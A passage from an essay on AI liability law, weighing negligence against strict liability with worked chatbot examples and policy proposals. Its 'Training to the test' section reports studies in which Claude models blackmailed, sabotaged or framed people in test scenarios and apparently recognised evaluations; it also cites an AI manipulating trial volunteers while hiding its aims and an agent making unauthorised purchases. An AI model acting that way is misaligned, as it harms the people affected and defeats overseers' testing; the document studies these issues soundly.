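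Suppose the chatbot brings in $4 million a year before the company pays for safety or damages. Under negligence, the company buys the safeguard and keeps $2 million. Under strict liability, it also pays for the remaining bleeds and loses $500,000, so it has to raise its prices, restrict what the chatbot discusses, or close it. If the chatbot's total value to everyone is only $4 million, closing it is the right result, because the safeguard and the remaining bleeds cost $4.5 million.

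But a chatbot can be worth much more than its owner earns from it. If people who use it for free gain another $3 million from correct answers, the total benefit is $7 million, and closing the chatbot does more harm than good. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence.

For this kind of problem, Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change which answers a company suppresses. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused code written by its model would train the model to refuse risky-looking requests, even if most were innocent and the government covered half its costs. To prevent that, the government would have to reward particular useful answers, which nobody knows how to do. The reply is convincing for a free general assistant but weaker for a health service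 that charges its patients, since the price already reflects much of what the advice is worth to them.

The line between care and activity is also less clear than the truck example suggests. If the company stops its chatbot from discussing painkillers, it is both taking a precaution and doing less of the activity. Courts also sometimes find that an activity is too dangerous to carry on. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

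A court could therefore find a developer negligent for releasing a very dangerous AI system, however carefully the developer had built it. It would be much less likely to find negligence in the release of a chatbot that causes five bleeds for every million questions, so Shavell's distinction still holds for ordinary products like that one.

### When victims don't sue

Many injured people never make a claim. Some don't connect the bleed with something a chatbot told them a week earlier, and others can't afford a lawyer or no longer have the conversation.

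If only one victim in four sues, strict liability costs the company $1.25 million a year without the safeguard. With it, the company pays $2 million for the safeguard and $625,000 in damages, a total of $2.625 million, so it skips the safeguard. More than 80% of victims would have to sue before strict liability made the safeguard worth buying. Negligence can work with fewer claims because a careful company owes nothing. If a careless company owes damages to every victim who sues, 40% is enough. When only one in four sues, the company saves money by skipping the safeguard under either rule.

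The law on shared blame can also leave victims with nothing. According to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), four American states and the District of Columbia bar a negligence claim if the victim was even 1% at fault. The company would argue that the woman was partly at fault because she could have read the ibuprofen label. Most other states would reduce her damages by her share of the blame and bar the claim only if that share reached half or more.

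One remedy is to multiply the damages. If one victim in four sues and each receives four times her loss, the company again faces $5 million without the safeguard and $4.5 million with it. Each successful claimant would get $2 million, which is $1.5 million more than her loss, to account for the victims who never sued.

American judges can't easily do this. They reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use them to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case. A legislature could set a fixed multiple, as American antitrust law does by tripling damages, but it would have to choose the number well. If damages were four times the loss and three victims in four sued, the company would save money by buying the second safeguard as well, even though that safeguard costs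 more than the harm it prevents.

### Harm too large to pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made the best-known case for going beyond negligence. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI systems like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, so that developers pay for the harm even if they were careful. His example is an accident in his own SUV. Under a negligence rule, a court would consider whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects that a developer that has done all the standard tests would similarly escape liability, even if its engineers knew that its safeguards probably wouldn't hold.

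Weil adds that nobody yet knows how to make very advanced systems reliably safe, so following best practice may not be enough, and waiting may be the sensible decision. Developers are better placed than regulators to judge this, and will have reason to judge it honestly if they have to pay for what goes wrong.

Ramakrishnan thinks this underestimates negligence law. A developer that told a jury its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent would risk punitive damages for releasing it. He searched for AI developers that had tried this defence in such cases and found none. In the Raine case, for example, OpenAI instead said it had tested the model thoroughly.

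He also points out that courts usually apply the dynamite rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and rarely apply it to anything in common use. The woman could not rely on the rule anyway, because one serious bleed for every 100,000 questions is too low a risk. If she wants strict liability, she will have to use product law.

Weil's most original proposal is that courts should award punitive damages after near misses, because no company could pay for the worst disasters. A developer whose system killed a million people would go bankrupt, and a still worse disaster would cost it nothing more. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Its developer would compensate them and also pay for the risk that a similar system might have hidden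 its aims until it could do far more damage.

If a disaster would kill a million people and each death is valued at $10 million, the harm comes to $10 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every such disaster, the developer should pay an extra $10 billion after each one, which a very large company could manage. If there are only 10, it should pay $1 trillion each time, which hardly any company could. Weil acknowledges this limit and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may have to approve AI systems in advance, as they do drugs. The proposal works worst against the danger that most worries him, a system that waits to misbehave until it can do serious damage, because such a system might produce no near misses at all.

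The name "punitive damages" is also misleading here, because a developer would owe the extra payment for creating risk, even if nobody there had been reckless. Using the same name for this payment and for punishment of recklessness would make it harder to single out a company whose manager read a warning and launched the system anyway.

Ramakrishnan believes that negligence handles the bankruptcy problem better. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm, and who can choose among three safety plans. The table shows what each plan costs, taking into account the chance of disaster.

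| Safety plan | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the company under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive plan is by far the best for the public. Under strict liability the company chooses the basic plan, because it can't lose more than its $5 billion. Under negligence a careful company owes no damages, and Ramakrishnan says this would give it a significant incentive to adopt either of the better plans. His figures support this only for the advanced plan. If a court would accept that plan as reasonable care, the company pays $50 million for it instead of $60 million for the basic plan and its risks. But if the court insists on the comprehensive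 plan, the company is better off keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

Ramakrishnan accepts that no form of liability gives adequate incentives when the harm is this large. He also warns that liability can make things worse, because a developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose and may rush out another risky product in the hope of earning enough to pay it.

Other critics think AI companies face too much liability already. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, fears that tort law could end the rapid growth of the American software industry, which people have generally found hard to sue. He also doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such enormous costs instead of calculating them. For more ordinary harms, he has suggested that AI companies and their business customers divide the risk by contract,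 with AI systems negotiating the terms, and that companies that do so get protection from lawsuits.

Contracts could work well for a hospital that buys a chatbot, since it has lawyers and can refuse a bad deal. They would do less for the hospital's patients, who have no chance to negotiate, and tort law exists largely for people in that position. Ball says the contracts could provide compensation for outsiders, but those outsiders would have no say in how much.

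### Training to the test

People who think a system's understanding should matter in law can reasonably reply that a court judging behaviour sees it only in situations somebody has observed, and that a company that knows how its chatbot will be judged can train it for those situations. If an official test had 500 questions about warfarin and ibuprofen, a chatbot trained on similar questions might get every one right and still approve naproxen, a closely related painkiller, for a patient on a different blood thinner. A pharmacist who understood why warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together would be unlikely to make that mistake.

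In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured this problem, though with ethics instead of medicines. They put Claude Sonnet 4 into fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and on average it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI refused to do such things lowered the rate only to 15%.

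Next they changed how they produced the examples, so that the AI in them behaved properly and also discussed its ethics and values more often. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much training text. They got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text by using a very different set of conversations, in which a *user* faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice.

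The advice examples also improved the model's results on a broader check of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that the test-like examples had not reduced misbehaviour on that check. They warn that training on examples similar to the test is risky, because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had already released, was trained partly in this way. It almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

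Sonnet 4.5 may also have scored well because it could tell when it was being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a researcher recalled that this was why it had scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. An AI developer might therefore accidentally sell a system that behaves better in tests than in use, which a drug company couldn't do with a pill.

Other work suggests that good behaviour in training is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given the same final training in good behaviour could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents about their intended character. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its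 behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The experiments don't establish that a model taught the reasons understands them, or that one taught the right answers only imitates. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a complete explanation of why some of their methods work, and the quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as before any of this training. They also judged success entirely by what the model did in other situations, so the results concern functional understanding and don't show whether Claude consciously grasps why blackmail is wrong.

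Training to the test is also a bigger problem under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, the company pays for injuries, and nobody can prepare a chatbot for every question that millions of patients will ask. If the company spent $200,000 on exam practice that prevented no bleeds, its yearly bill would rise from $5 million to $5.2 million. Under negligence, a judge might take the exam score as proof of reasonable care, and the company would then have spent $200,000 instead of $2 million. Judges can prevent this by giving weight only to tests whose questions the developer had not seen or trained on.

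Evidence about a system's understanding can still be useful. Suppose two chatbots make equally few mistakes on a good test, but experts show that one represents the risk of bleeding in general while the other matches pairs of drug names. The first will probably make fewer mistakes about a newly approved drug. Its insurer could reasonably charge less, and its developer could cite the finding as evidence that the design was chosen with care.

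But this is evidence about risk, and neither claimants nor companies should have to prove it. A patient bleeds just as badly if the first chatbot approves a dangerous combination, and there is nobody to compensate if the second never approves one. Requiring proof of understanding would also bring back the original problem, because developers would train for whatever sign of it the courts had chosen.

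Internal evidence deserves the most weight where there are no injuries to count. A regulator deciding whether to allow a system that could cause a catastrophe can't wait to see whether it does, and neither can a court estimating the risk behind one of Weil's near misses. Both would want to know whether the system's good behaviour was likely to continue in untested situations.

### Companies that would rather not know

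Even a "should have known" rule gives companies a reason to avoid testing. As Ramakrishnan explains, a company can use its test reports to show that it was careful, but the victim's lawyers can use the same reports to prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. This has long been a problem with toxic chemicals. He thinks it is worse for AI, because most of the experts on the risks work for the companies that create them.

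Strict liability solves only part of the problem. A company's guilty knowledge no longer decides whether it pays, but it still affects how much, through punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Victims also still have to prove what caused the harm, which can encourage a company to release its product in a more dangerous way. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer is deciding whether to let people download a model or only use it through the company's own servers. If criminals use a downloaded copy to attack a power grid, the victims may never prove which model was used, whereas the company's servers would have a record. In a negligence case, a jury could at least count the choice to allow downloads against the developer.

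The health chatbot's company could do something similar by deleting conversations after a week. If only one victim in four could then prove what the chatbot had said, strict liability would cost the company $1.25 million instead of $5 million, and the company would no longer buy the safeguard. A law could require companies to keep conversations about medicines until the time limit for suing had passed, and let courts accept the patient's account if a company hadn't. But storing millions of people's medical questions for years has dangers of its own. Sending each user a copy instead would avoid some of them, though only users who kept the copy could use it as evidence.

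Legislatures could also make developers pay for failing to look for harms. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer loses a case and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose that kind of harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for it. After a catastrophe, he would consider making the company's directors pay personally if they had hired no such experts. Independence matters because a company that has to test, but would prefer to find nothing, can easily design a test that finds nothing. Someone outside the company should therefore choose the questions used to test a health chatbot.

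He doubts that such changes would be enough for the most powerful systems, and wants regulators or independent bodies to have the legal power to check that developers are investigating the risks properly. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He has changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities, which then seemed distant, are now emerging.

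A gentler approach is to reduce the legal risk companies face when they look for problems in their AI systems. American evidence rules already prevent claimants from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, partly so that fear of a lawsuit does not discourage the repairs. A 2005 federal law protects the confidential reports that hospitals make to patient safety organisations about their mistakes, but patients' original medical records can still be used in court.

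Something similar could work for AI. If the company promptly gave a regulator the findings of its own analysis of why its chatbot failed, and fixed the problem, that analysis would stay out of the trial. A manager who read the analysis and did nothing would get no protection. The conversations, the test results and the version of the chatbot that the patient used would still be available as evidence. The woman would lose very little, since her lawyers could still ask the chatbot her question a few hundred times.

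Outside researchers also need protection, because a company's terms of use may forbid the testing that finds dangerous answers. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue, or close the accounts of, researchers who test their systems in good faith. This promise would place very little burden on an honest company.

Safe harbours go further and protect a company from liability itself if it meets certain conditions. Haykel describes two American proposals from 2025. California's SB 813 would have private organisations, licensed by the state's attorney general, audit and certify AI developers. Developers could then use their certification as a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from claims over mistakes their systems made while licensed professionals were using them, if the developers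 published detailed information about the systems' uses and failures.

The RISE Act would not affect the woman's claim, because she asked the chatbot herself. If her doctor had asked it and passed on the answer, he would have to pay instead of the developer. The published information might have helped the doctor see the danger, but the law would have given the developer less reason to build the safeguard, which the doctor could not have built himself.

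Haykel has several objections to SB 813. The certifiers would need developers as customers, so they might compete by being lenient. An audit could be out of date within months, and the attorney general might lack the expertise to notice. Developers with the most to hide could choose not to apply. He also thinks the science may be too immature to justify protecting anyone. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on groceries without asking him, despite OpenAI's safeguards against unauthorised purchases.

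If a certificate costs $300,000 and protects the health chatbot's company from every claim, the company will buy it and skip the $2 million safeguard, unless the certifier requires the safeguard. The five people whom the safeguard would have protected will then suffer bleeding, and nobody will owe them compensation.

A safe harbour that covered only punitive damages would avoid this. The company would still owe each victim full compensation, so it would have the same reason as before to buy the safeguard. It could also test the chatbot thoroughly and record what it found, without worrying that a jury would use the report to punish it for testing.
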